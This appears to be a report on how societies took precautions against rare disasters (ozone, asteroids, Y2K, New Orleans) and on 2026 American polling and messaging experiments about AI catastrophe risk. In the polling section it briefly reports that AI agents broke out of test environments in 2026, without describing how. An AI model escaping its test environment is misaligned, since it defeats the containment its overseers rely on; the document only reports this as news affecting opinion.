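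The hole harmed almost nobody, but it still mattered politically because it proved that the ozone layer could change suddenly, and satellite maps made it visible. The people who used this evidence were mostly scientists and officials, including Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, and George Shultz, the American secretary of state. DuPont, the largest producer, endorsed international limits in 1986. It faced possible US rules that its foreign competitors would escape, and it expected to have substitutes to sell within about five years if regulation created a market for them.

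The American government estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of more than $3 trillion by 2165, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the benefits were overstated tenfold, they would have far exceeded the cost. Governments also designed the treaty so that they could tighten it, and did so repeatedly after scientists confirmed the cause of ozone depletion. They have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

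### The asteroid search

An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years. If such an impact killed a billion people, the average toll would be 2,000 deaths a year, but in almost every year nobody would die. No hazard fits Wiener's account of neglect better. Astronomers who warned about asteroids also had to put up with jokes, since most people knew the subject from science fiction.

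In 1990, a year after an asteroid passed within twice the distance of the Moon, Congress asked NASA to study the problem. A committee of astronomers replied in 1992 with a plan for a network of telescopes, but Congress did not fund it. In 1993 astronomers found that a broken comet, Shoemaker–Levy 9, was going to hit Jupiter. The pieces struck over a week in July 1994, and some left dark marks about as wide as the Earth. That same week, a House committee voted to tell NASA to plan a search for every large object that might threaten the Earth.

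This was close to an ideal focusing event because it was sudden and spectacular, everyone saw it at once, and the damage was on another planet. Even so, NASA did not formally commit to the search until 1998, when it promised to find 90% of kilometre-sized near-Earth asteroids within ten years. It reached that goal around 2010, spending only about $4 million a year for much of the period.

The search was cheap because it mostly involved gathering information. The chance that a large asteroid will hit in the next century is about 1 in 5,000, so astronomers were almost certain to find that nothing was coming. They have found no kilometre-sized asteroid on course to hit the Earth in that time. If they had found one, governments would have had to consider a far more expensive response, but they would probably have had decades to prepare.

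Money for the next step, finding smaller asteroids, has been much harder to get. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but did not fund the telescope needed to do so, and NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. NASA's budget for the work had already risen substantially by February 2013, when an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people. The budget doubled the next year, from about $20 million to $40 million.

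### Year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so 1999 was "99" and 2000 would be "00". A program that subtracted one year from another might calculate that a loan taken out in 1999 was 99 years overdue, or stop working. Programmers had known of the flaw for decades and left it, partly because computer memory had once been expensive and partly because they expected someone to replace the programs before 2000.

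Unlike the other hazards, Y2K had an exact deadline, and anyone could test for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Some failures also happened early. In 1997 a grocer near Detroit sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Failed tests and early faults persuaded people much as a disaster would have, because a manager could see the company's own payroll program fail instead of having to imagine the danger.

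Programmers and consultants raised the alarm about the Y2K bug, and auditors, bank regulators and a few legislators took it up. Companies paid for most of the work. Because they would have suffered the failures themselves, they had much more reason to prevent them than a firm has when its product endangers other people. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. The federal government spent more than $8 billion of the U.S. total.

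Before 1 January 2000, engineers found and fixed many computer systems that had failed tests for the Y2K bug. Very little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented. Sceptics had a good argument, because countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less and also had few serious failures. But those countries depended less on old computer systems, and they could use corrected software that companies elsewhere had already paid for. The comparison suggests that some of the money was wasted, especially on replacing equipment that could have been repaired after it failed, but it does not show that the bug was harmless.

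### New Orleans before Katrina

Much of New Orleans lies below sea level, and a hurricane flooded part of it in 1965. In response, Congress authorised better levees, which engineers expected to finish in about 13 years. The levees were still incomplete 40 years later. In 2002 the local newspaper published a long series on what a stronger hurricane would do. In July 2004 officials rehearsed their response to an imaginary storm called Pam that overtopped the levees and killed more than 60,000 people. Hurricane Katrina arrived 13 months later and killed well over 1,000.

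New Orleans had clear, specific, official warnings before Hurricane Katrina and had lived through a smaller version of the disaster, but there was no cheap remedy. A 1998 plan to rebuild the coastal wetlands that weaken storms would have cost about $14 billion, and the city could not on its own pay for that or for much stronger levees. The federal government paid for most of the levee work, and the state and local boards owed a share. Each could wait for the others, and no deadline forced a decision. Within a few years of the flood, Congress provided about $14 billion for new defences.

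National attention had also moved elsewhere. Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* describes how the federal disaster agency lost influence after 2001. The new administration abolished Project Impact, which had helped communities reduce their risks, and Congress cut funding for similar work and made local governments pay a larger share. The attacks of 11 September sped up a decline that had already begun. Congress moved the agency into a new Department of Homeland Security, where terrorism came first, and took away its responsibility for preparedness. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, a study of Katrina by Birkland and a colleague found that this shift eroded the government's capacity more than the division of powers between Washington and the states did.

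A focusing event can therefore make a country less ready for a different danger. This effect explains the poor emergency response better than it explains the flood, because the Army Corps of Engineers, not the disaster agency, built the levees. Some of the Corps's floodwalls collapsed before the water reached the top. Most published warnings had been about a storm too big for the levees, and few people had asked whether the levees would perform as designed.

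### What the successes had in common

| Danger | What people could observe beforehand | Who pressed hardest | Who paid, and how much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The new technique, but no harm | Scientists | Laboratories and funders, modest |
| Ozone loss | The ozone hole, cause uncertain | Scientists and officials, then DuPont | Producers and consumers, about $21 billion in the US |
| Asteroids | A comet hitting Jupiter | Astronomers and a few legislators | Taxpayers, about $4 million a year |
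| Y2K | Failed tests and small faults | Programmers, auditors and regulators | Mostly the firms at risk, $300–600 billion |
| New Orleans flood | An earlier flood, a rehearsal | Scientists, journalists and local officials | Taxpayers, at least $14 billion, mostly unspent |

The cost of a precaution mattered less than whether the people paying for it also stood to benefit. Y2K was the most expensive item in the table, but companies were repairing their own computers to protect themselves. DuPont could expect to recover some of its losses by selling substitutes. Taxpayers in Ohio, however, had little to gain from a levee in Louisiana.

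The successes also depended on a few people being able to carry out the decision. The NIH controlled most of the money for recombinant DNA research, a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one agency could run the asteroid search. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looks at six cases in which private actors restrained themselves, and similarly finds that restraint was more likely when the field was small, the risk was salient, respected scientists gave their support and the government seemed ready to step in.

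In each case someone also had a remedy ready. Astronomers had published their search plan two years before the comet struck Jupiter, ozone negotiators already had the Vienna Convention to build on, and Dutch engineers had plans for closing the sea inlets before the 1953 flood. But New Orleans had plans as well, so having a plan is not enough.

Few of these precautions had broad public demand behind them. American shoppers did help bring about the ban on CFC sprays, the best example here of ordinary people supporting precaution based on a theory. The public played little part in the Montreal negotiations or the asteroid search, and it joined the debate over recombinant DNA after scientists had restricted their own work. Voters also had little to do with the American influenza plan of 2005. Officials can apparently take precautions without public pressure when the cost is small or those paying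 are willing, and when no powerful group objects.

### When alarming events lead to treaties

A country that takes precautions alone may gain little, as with CFCs. Analysts often cite five conditions to explain why some alarming events lead to international agreements: harm that crosses borders, a clear cause, an existing organisation that can bring governments together, a workable solution, and interests that do not conflict too badly.

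Nuclear accidents fit this list fairly well. In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and about 140,000 people left their homes. Little radiation escaped and none did harm abroad, so other governments studied the accident but signed no treaty. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, fallout spread across Europe, and workers at a Swedish power station detected it before the Soviet government admitted the accident. Within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members included the Soviet Union and its rivals.

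Those conventions were also easy for governments to accept. They require countries to warn each other of an accident and make it easier to give help, but they do not limit how anyone builds or runs a reactor. Governments did not adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994, and it left enforcement largely to each country. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, which received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan.

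Other cases fit the list less well. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole, so a clear cause is not essential if a sound theory already exists. COVID-19 did enormous harm in every country and the World Health Organization could organise talks, yet the treaty that followed is still not open for signature, because rich and poor countries want different things from it. Governments have also made agreements without an accident to prompt them. In 1967 they banned nuclear weapons from orbit before anyone had stationed one there, which was easier because no country had to give anything up.

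In these comparisons, compatible interests are the most important condition, followed by an existing organisation or draft. The evidence is thin, however, because five conditions that can each be present or absent combine in 32 ways, and there are only a handful of cases. Analysts also know how each case ended when they judge whether interests were compatible, so they can easily find the answer they expect.

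### How much these cases can prove

The successes in this section were chosen because governments acted, so they cannot be used to estimate how often governments act. Searches for more cases have found few. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for early efforts against novel dangers that most leading scientists did not yet take seriously, and listed four. All concerned nuclear weapons, and three involved the physicist Leó Szilárd, who in 1936 persuaded the British Admiralty to keep his patent on the nuclear chain reaction secret. The fourth was a novel by H. G. Wells. One of Szilárd's efforts was the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to pursue the atomic bomb before Germany did, and so helped to create a new danger. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counts at least two occasions when scientists called for a halt to their own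 research while they discussed the risks.

Examples of early action may be rare because governments seldom act early, or because people forget the actions that worked. If a regulator bans a dangerous chemical in time, historians have no disaster to write about. The failures people remember are also unusual, because a neglected warning becomes famous only if the disaster happens. Many other cities may have ignored a warning, as New Orleans did, and so far been lucky.

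It is also hard to prove that a prevented disaster would have occurred. The evidence is strongest for the ozone treaty, because scientists later measured the chlorine destroying the ozone and could calculate what more CFCs would have done. In a 2009 simulation by NASA scientists, unchecked growth in CFCs destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Y2K repairs certainly prevented many failures, but nobody knows how serious those failures would have been together. The asteroid search has so far found no large asteroid that needs deflecting, and the feared epidemics from recombinant DNA were probably never likely.

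So only one of the four precautions clearly prevented a global catastrophe. The other three may still have been wise, since people had to decide before they knew what would happen. But a voter looking back sees one success and three cases in which experts raised an alarm, other people paid for the precautions, and nothing much happened.

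## How much precaution against AI catastrophe does the public want?

Officials could search for asteroids without much public pressure because the search was cheap and no industry opposed it. Strict limits on AI would cost far more, and AI companies would resist some of them, so politicians would probably need voters' support to impose them. Most Americans already say they want AI to develop more slowly and under stricter rules. But very few name it among the country's most important problems, and many trust neither party to deal with it.

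### What Americans said in autumn 2026

The most reliable polls use probability samples, in which the pollster picks people at random instead of letting them volunteer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, shows how much sampling can matter. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question.

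Roser compared five recent probability surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. Pew surveyed 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026 about the increased use of AI in daily life. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. The concerned outnumbered the excited by more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. In the latest of the five surveys, which Ipsos conducted with 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, 17% said AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% said it was "extremely good".

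The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September about the speed and control of AI. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, about a quarter thought the pace was right, and 8% wanted it faster (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

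Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, has the strongest figures:

- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.
- 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it.
- 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

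Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Only a minority therefore supports a halt, though that minority is large for such a drastic step.

### How wording changes the fear of extinction

Quinnipiac's 73% depends heavily on the question's wording: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" YouGov (2023) found less concern with blunter wording, and did so again in March 2026 when it asked about technology in general. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll for the magazine The Argument that asked 3,008 registered voters how likely extinction was.

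| Pollster and date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% |
| YouGov, November 2023 | Concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 43% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will do so | 41% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Think it likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

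The answers can be consistent. An event with odds of one in a thousand "could potentially" happen, and someone who doesn't expect extinction may still say they are very concerned because it would be terrible. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to human survival. That is reasonable if "risk" includes very small chances, but only about a quarter of voters think extinction is likely. People can also want protection from a disaster they think is unlikely, since few people who insure their house expect it to burn down.

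Answers to the question about the end of the human race seem fairly robust to smaller changes in the survey. In 2023 YouGov reran an earlier poll without first telling people about a proposed pause in AI development, and let them answer that AI ending humanity was impossible. In the new version 46% were concerned, almost the same share as before, and 10% chose "impossible".

### Did the incidents of 2026 change minds?

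Between July and September 2026, the public learned that AI agents had broken out of test environments. Quinnipiac asked an identically worded question before and after this news, which helps show whether opinion changed. In March, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and in September 53% did. The share who said it would do more good than harm was 34% both times.

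Most of the change in Quinnipiac's figures came before the incidents. The share answering "more harm" rose by 11 points in the year to March, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and the Bentley University survey by Gallup (2026) also found large increases in worry about jobs before the incidents.

| Question | Earlier | Later |
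|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, April 2025 | 55%, March 2026 |
| The same question | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI will reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56%, April 2025 | 70%, March 2026 |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years (Gallup) | 73%, 2025 | 79%, May 2026 |

The flat result for September is weaker evidence than it looks. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people in March, and with samples of that size chance can move a result by about four points, so the poll could have missed a small rise. The question is also a poor test of alarm. The escaped AI agents had not affected anyone's daily life, so a person could be alarmed by the news and still expect AI to do the same good or harm in daily life as before.

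Other polling gives some sign that opinion has moved. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll for The Economist on 18–21 September in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. But concern was already rising before July, so the incidents may not have caused any increase by September. By then, the leaders of several AI companies had also called for a slowdown, and an election campaign was under way.

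Concern about extinction has risen and fallen without any such incident. On the YouGov question, it fell from 46% and 43% in 2023 to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, and YouGov found that it rose again during 2025. A rise of five or ten points after the incidents would therefore be similar in size to earlier changes in responses to the same question.

Comparing results from different pollsters would be even more misleading. YouGov (2026) found in May that 71% thought AI was developing too fast, and AP-NORC found 64% in September. The polls used different samples and methods, so the lower figure in September doesn't show that the incidents reassured people.

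### Making people choose

Some people agree with almost anything a pollster puts to them, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is open to this bias because it asked only whether people supported a single policy. A better test makes people choose between two attractive options. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked registered voters whether they preferred careful development of AI to manage the risks or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose careful development, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025).

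Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, went further with a conjoint experiment, which shows people pairs of invented options and varies several features of each at random. Their options were proposals for regulating AI, with three features:

- The aim was either to promote innovation or to ensure safety.
- Either the government or the technology companies would be in charge.
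- The rules would be either national or international.

Someone might have to choose between a national safety law run by the government and an international innovation scheme run by companies. Nobody had to say outright whether they cared about safety. But the proposals combined features at random, so if people chose the ones aimed at safety more often, that aim must be the reason.

In December 2025, the survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. Who was in charge and whether the rules were national or international affected their choices only about a quarter as much.

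The 56% understates the preference a little, because in many pairs both proposals had the same aim. If the features were independent, half of all pairs would match like this, and a safety proposal in those pairs would win half the time on average. To bring the overall figure to 56%, safety proposals must then have won about 62% of the pairs in which the aims differed. That is a clear majority, but well below the 86% who supported safety standards when Quinnipiac asked about nothing else. The two questions differ in too many ways for the gap to measure agreement bias, but the gap suggests that many people hold the preference weakly enough for other features to outweigh it.

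People preferred safety most strongly in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and less strongly in India. In China the preference was too small to rule out chance, even though Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation. That may partly reflect a general tendency to agree with survey statements, or people in China may want regulation for reasons other than safety.

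In Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom, people preferred international rules. People in China preferred national ones, and Americans had no clear preference. Fox News (2026) likewise found American voters split 51% to 49% in May on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries. An agreement to restrain the most advanced AI would need both the United States and China, the two countries in the study where people did not prefer international rules.

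Before the incidents, Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and war, but not about catastrophe. The preference for safety was about the same in all three areas, so it may well extend to catastrophe. It was also stronger among people who thought AI was risky and unpredictable. This suggests that support for safety rules might rise if an event makes AI seem riskier, but it doesn't prove it, because people with different opinions of AI also differ in other ways.

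### What people would give up

Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, so to them slower development is a benefit, although Quinnipiac presented it as a drawback. Asking whether they would give up a specific amount of something they want to keep, such as cheap services or a new medicine, would be a harder test of their support for precaution.

The questions about China come closer to measuring what people would give up for safety, since politicians often warn about falling behind a rival. That argument persuaded few people in the Fox News poll. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to prioritise competition with China, while eight in ten said the same of human control. But national rivalry is still remote from most people's lives, and none of these pollsters asked whether people would accept higher prices or taxes for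 AI safety.

Many Americans might lose little at first if AI were restricted. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, 26% never used AI tools and only 18% used them at least once a day. If some people support precaution because they don't use AI, that support could weaken as more of them come to depend on it.

In the same survey, more people were unsure when the question was about a specific policy. Three-quarters wanted more regulation of AI, and only 11% were unsure. But when YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, a live dispute in Washington, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favour and 30% were unsure. As with the dam in Bechtel and Mannino's survey, people seem to be expressing a general preference for safety, and a politician could not safely infer their views on a particular bill from that.

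### A low priority

AI comes near the bottom when pollsters ask voters what matters most. In Puck's *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 4% of likely voters picked AI as one of the country's two biggest issues. The figure was again 4% in the July edition (Puck, 2026), compared with 45% for the cost of living and 30% for political corruption. When Gallup (2026) asked people that same month to name the country's most important problem in their own words, almost nobody mentioned technology.

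These polls came before most of the news about escaped agents. But in a September poll, 1,502 registered voters ranked AI last of 13 issues (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). The poll was commissioned by a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician who favours regulating AI, so it had no reason to want a low ranking.

In the poll that Jain describes, 27% of voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. More than nine in ten of them (25% of all voters) did not name AI as one of their top two issues, which leaves about 2% of voters who thought extinction likely and named AI.

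Jain's title says these voters "don't care", which is too harsh. People answering a question about the biggest issues today may leave out a danger they expect in 50 years. They may also think nobody can do anything about it. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Some people may have said extinction was likely without having thought about it before.

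Many people expect AI to affect others more than themselves, which is another reason for them to rank it low. In YouGov's spring survey, 61% thought AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% said that of their own life. Similarly, 46% expected negative effects on society, while 28% expected negative effects on their own life. Coastal residents showed the same optimism about themselves before hurricanes.

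Priorities can still change. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in a January online survey of 8,559 people, but it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year (Blue Rose Research, 2026).

### Which dangers people have in mind

The public is more worried about people using AI to do harm than about AI acting by itself. When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. When Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 worries, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked well above the rest.

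This matters less for catastrophe policy than it may seem, because misuse could also cause a catastrophe. A rule that companies must test whether a system can help build a biological weapon would appeal to the 52%, and the same inspectors could test whether the system evades human control. But much of the misuse that people fear is on a smaller scale, such as scams, and stopping it calls for different rules from stopping an engineered pandemic.

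Jobs are the larger competing concern. In the AP-NORC poll, people were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under human control. Theusch's biggest worry was self-driving trucks, not the robots of *Terminator*. McClain and Park (2026) found in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that young people's growing concern centred on work. In the Gallup survey, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year.

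Even the worry about jobs is mostly about other people's jobs. In YouGov's spring survey, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, but only 36% of workers were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. In the United Kingdom, King's College London found that 55% of workers were not worried about AI replacing them.

Electricity bills are a more immediate complaint, because data centres use a lot of power. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 29% named higher electricity costs as their main concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

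These worries could help people who want precaution against catastrophe by bringing more voters to the subject. But a subsidy for laid-off workers or a limit on data centres' electricity prices would satisfy many worried voters without changing the most dangerous systems.

### Distrust of companies and parties

Most Americans have little trust in AI companies. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, and 3% had a lot. In May, 78% told CBS News (2026) that AI companies were seeking more power for themselves. According to Semafor, 27% of people in the Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

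Distrust of companies is a reason to want outside rules, but people don't have much faith in those who would write them. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy. Fox News (2026) reported a 51% to 46% advantage for the Democrats in April, when almost everyone picked one of the two parties, but that advantage meant little because many people choose "neither" when a poll offers it. Confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly was also low, at 39% in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, in Fox News polls that RealClearPolling cites.

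In the seven-country study, people who distrusted their government were about as likely as others to say that AI requires regulation, so distrust doesn't seem to stop people from wanting it. Distrust may have more effect on how people vote, because someone who wants AI rules but expects neither party to deliver them has no reason to switch parties over the issue.

The parties' supporters may also be moving apart. In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly, and President Trump had opposed slowing it down. Pew's June survey had found a gap of only seven points in the share more concerned than excited about AI, though that was a different question. A clear division between the parties would at least give voters a choice, but it could also lead to the kind of deadlock that follows school shootings.

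### The midterm elections

The November 2026 elections were the first real test of whether these opinions affected votes. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) describes AI as newly prominent in the campaign and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda. Candidates of both parties talked about job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

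The AI policy publication Transformer (2026) gives a more cautious account in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. According to the article, AI did not seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, and groups that favour safety rules did well. In Transformer's view, these results made strong legislation much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature.

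These results may mean that voters punished politicians who were close to an unpopular industry. Polls before the election make that plausible. In January, *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 55% of voters in closely fought Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its potential for growth.

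Alternatively, AI may have had little to do with the election results. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters in July what they most wanted candidates to discuss, economic issues came first. In a year when one party wins almost everywhere, any group that mostly backed its candidates will look successful. A campaign group that picks likely winners will also have a good record even if it changes no votes. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to compare similar candidates who took different positions on it. The industry's opponents did not always win, either. Bores, whom Gold describes as a top target of the AI industry, lost a bid for Congress in New York earlier in the year.

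The second reading fits the polls on priorities better. The campaign also shows little about demand for precaution against catastrophe, because most of what candidates said about AI concerned work, bills and children. Politicians may still act on the first reading, since many legislators have to guess why they won. Those who now believe that opposing the AI industry is safe, or that taking its money is risky, may vote differently even if they are wrong.

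### Opinion, salience or trust?

Public opinion is not the main obstacle to moderate precautions, but it may be an obstacle to stronger measures. People in both American parties, and in most of the countries that Lundgren and Tallberg studied, favour safety over innovation or a lead over China. But fewer than a third of Americans want to stop developing powerful systems even temporarily, and nobody knows how many would support slower development if it meant giving something up.

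Low salience limits the political effect of public concern about AI more than distrust does. About one voter in 25 counts AI among the top two issues, and only some of those are thinking of catastrophe, so a legislator who ignores AI safety risks very few votes. Distrust further reduces the effect of what attention there is, because neither party can expect much credit for acting.

More attention to AI would therefore help only if some of it went to catastrophe. If it went to jobs and electricity bills, as it did in the 2026 campaign, Congress could respond with popular laws on both and leave the risk of catastrophe unchanged.

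## Can information and messages build support before a disaster?

Campaigners for precaution cannot show voters a disaster that has not happened, so they rely on statistics, arguments and stories. In experiments, these often change people's stated views within minutes. It is much less certain that the change lasts or leads people to act.

### Restating the odds

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any one year, which a homeowner can easily dismiss. Howard Kunreuther recommended giving the chance over a longer period, such as the 25 years someone might own a house. The chance of at least one flood in that time is:

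1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.78 = 0.22

A property owner who hears of a 1-in-100-year flood may assume it won't come in their lifetime, according to Insurance Journal. A better than 1-in-5 chance of such a flood within 25 years is harder to ignore, though both descriptions are accurate if the yearly risk stays at 1%.

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein tried the same idea with seat belts in the 1970s, when most Americans did not wear them. The chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, but over a driving lifetime of about 40,000 trips it was about 1 in 100. Fewer than 10% of people who read the figures for one trip said the information would make them use a belt more. Among those who read the lifetime figures, 39% said so. The lifetime group was also more favourable to laws requiring belts or airbags.

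Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther later ran six experiments in which people with real money at stake decided repeatedly whether to protect themselves against a rare loss. They were more likely to do so when shown the odds of a loss over a longer period, and the effect did not fade as they made more decisions and saw the results. Unlike the students in the button-pressing experiment, these participants were told the odds and also saw outcomes, and how the odds were described still affected their choices. But the experiments were much shorter than 25 dry years, so they don't show whether the effect would last that long.

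Restating a yearly chance as a chance over a longer period helps less with AI, because there is no agreed yearly figure to convert. Someone who rejects a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe will also reject the roughly 10% chance per century that follows from it.

### Fear and something to do

In 1965 the psychologist Howard Leventhal and two colleagues published an experiment on tetanus vaccination at Yale University. Students read either a frightening booklet about the disease or a milder one. Some also received a campus map showing the health centre and advice on fitting a visit into their week. The frightening booklet made students keener on vaccination but no more likely to get vaccinated. About 28% of the students with the map and advice got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those without them. Another group received the practical advice but neither booklet, and none of them got vaccinated.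 Some alarm seems to have been necessary, but it led few students to get vaccinated without the practical advice.

People who felt fearful were more likely to support climate policies, and people who felt dread were less likely to, according to *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), a press release about research at Anglia Ruskin University. The researchers measured how people already felt and did not try to frighten them, so the emotions may not have caused the difference.

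Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford, part-funded by Lightspeed Grants. The experiment randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One group read a frightening article about catastrophic risk from AI, another read one that was hopeful about solutions, a third read one that mixed the two, and the fourth was a control group.

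- The frightening article raised people's estimates of the danger most. The share who gave existential risk the highest rating was 9%, compared with 2% in the control group.
- All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be chance.
- The frightening article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

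People who thought regulation would work were more likely to support it, which may explain why the hopeful article was so effective. Johanna urges caution about the results, and the experiment used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could have produced the effect. Still, the results suggest that campaigners for regulation should describe the danger and also explain how regulation would reduce it.

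### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think people should not hear about AI catastrophe, because it distracts them from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Two took place in the United States, and the other was split between the United States and the United Kingdom.

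Participants in three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, one about present harms and one about benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not style. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risks changed the ratings.

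| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

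The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which did not recur in the larger June experiment. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Reading five headlines slightly changed people's views of catastrophe but did not consistently change their views of present harms.

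The experiments do not show whether talk of catastrophe distracts institutions, which have limited staff to divide among risks even if individuals can worry about several at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that such talk can divert funding, expertise and regulators' attention from present harms. The philosophical review *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds little support for this claim. It concludes that attention to present harms has not fallen, and in some cases has grown, alongside discussion of existential risk.

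### Catastrophe or harms close to home?

Campaigners who take AI catastrophe seriously disagree about whether to lead with it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at two organisations concerned with AI risks and at a campaign agency, argue for talking about jobs, relationships and children instead. They think messages about catastrophe work poorly because people fear death, see no personal link to the threat and tend to underestimate exponential growth.

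Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so people may respond to messages about catastrophe if they involve a danger people already recognise.

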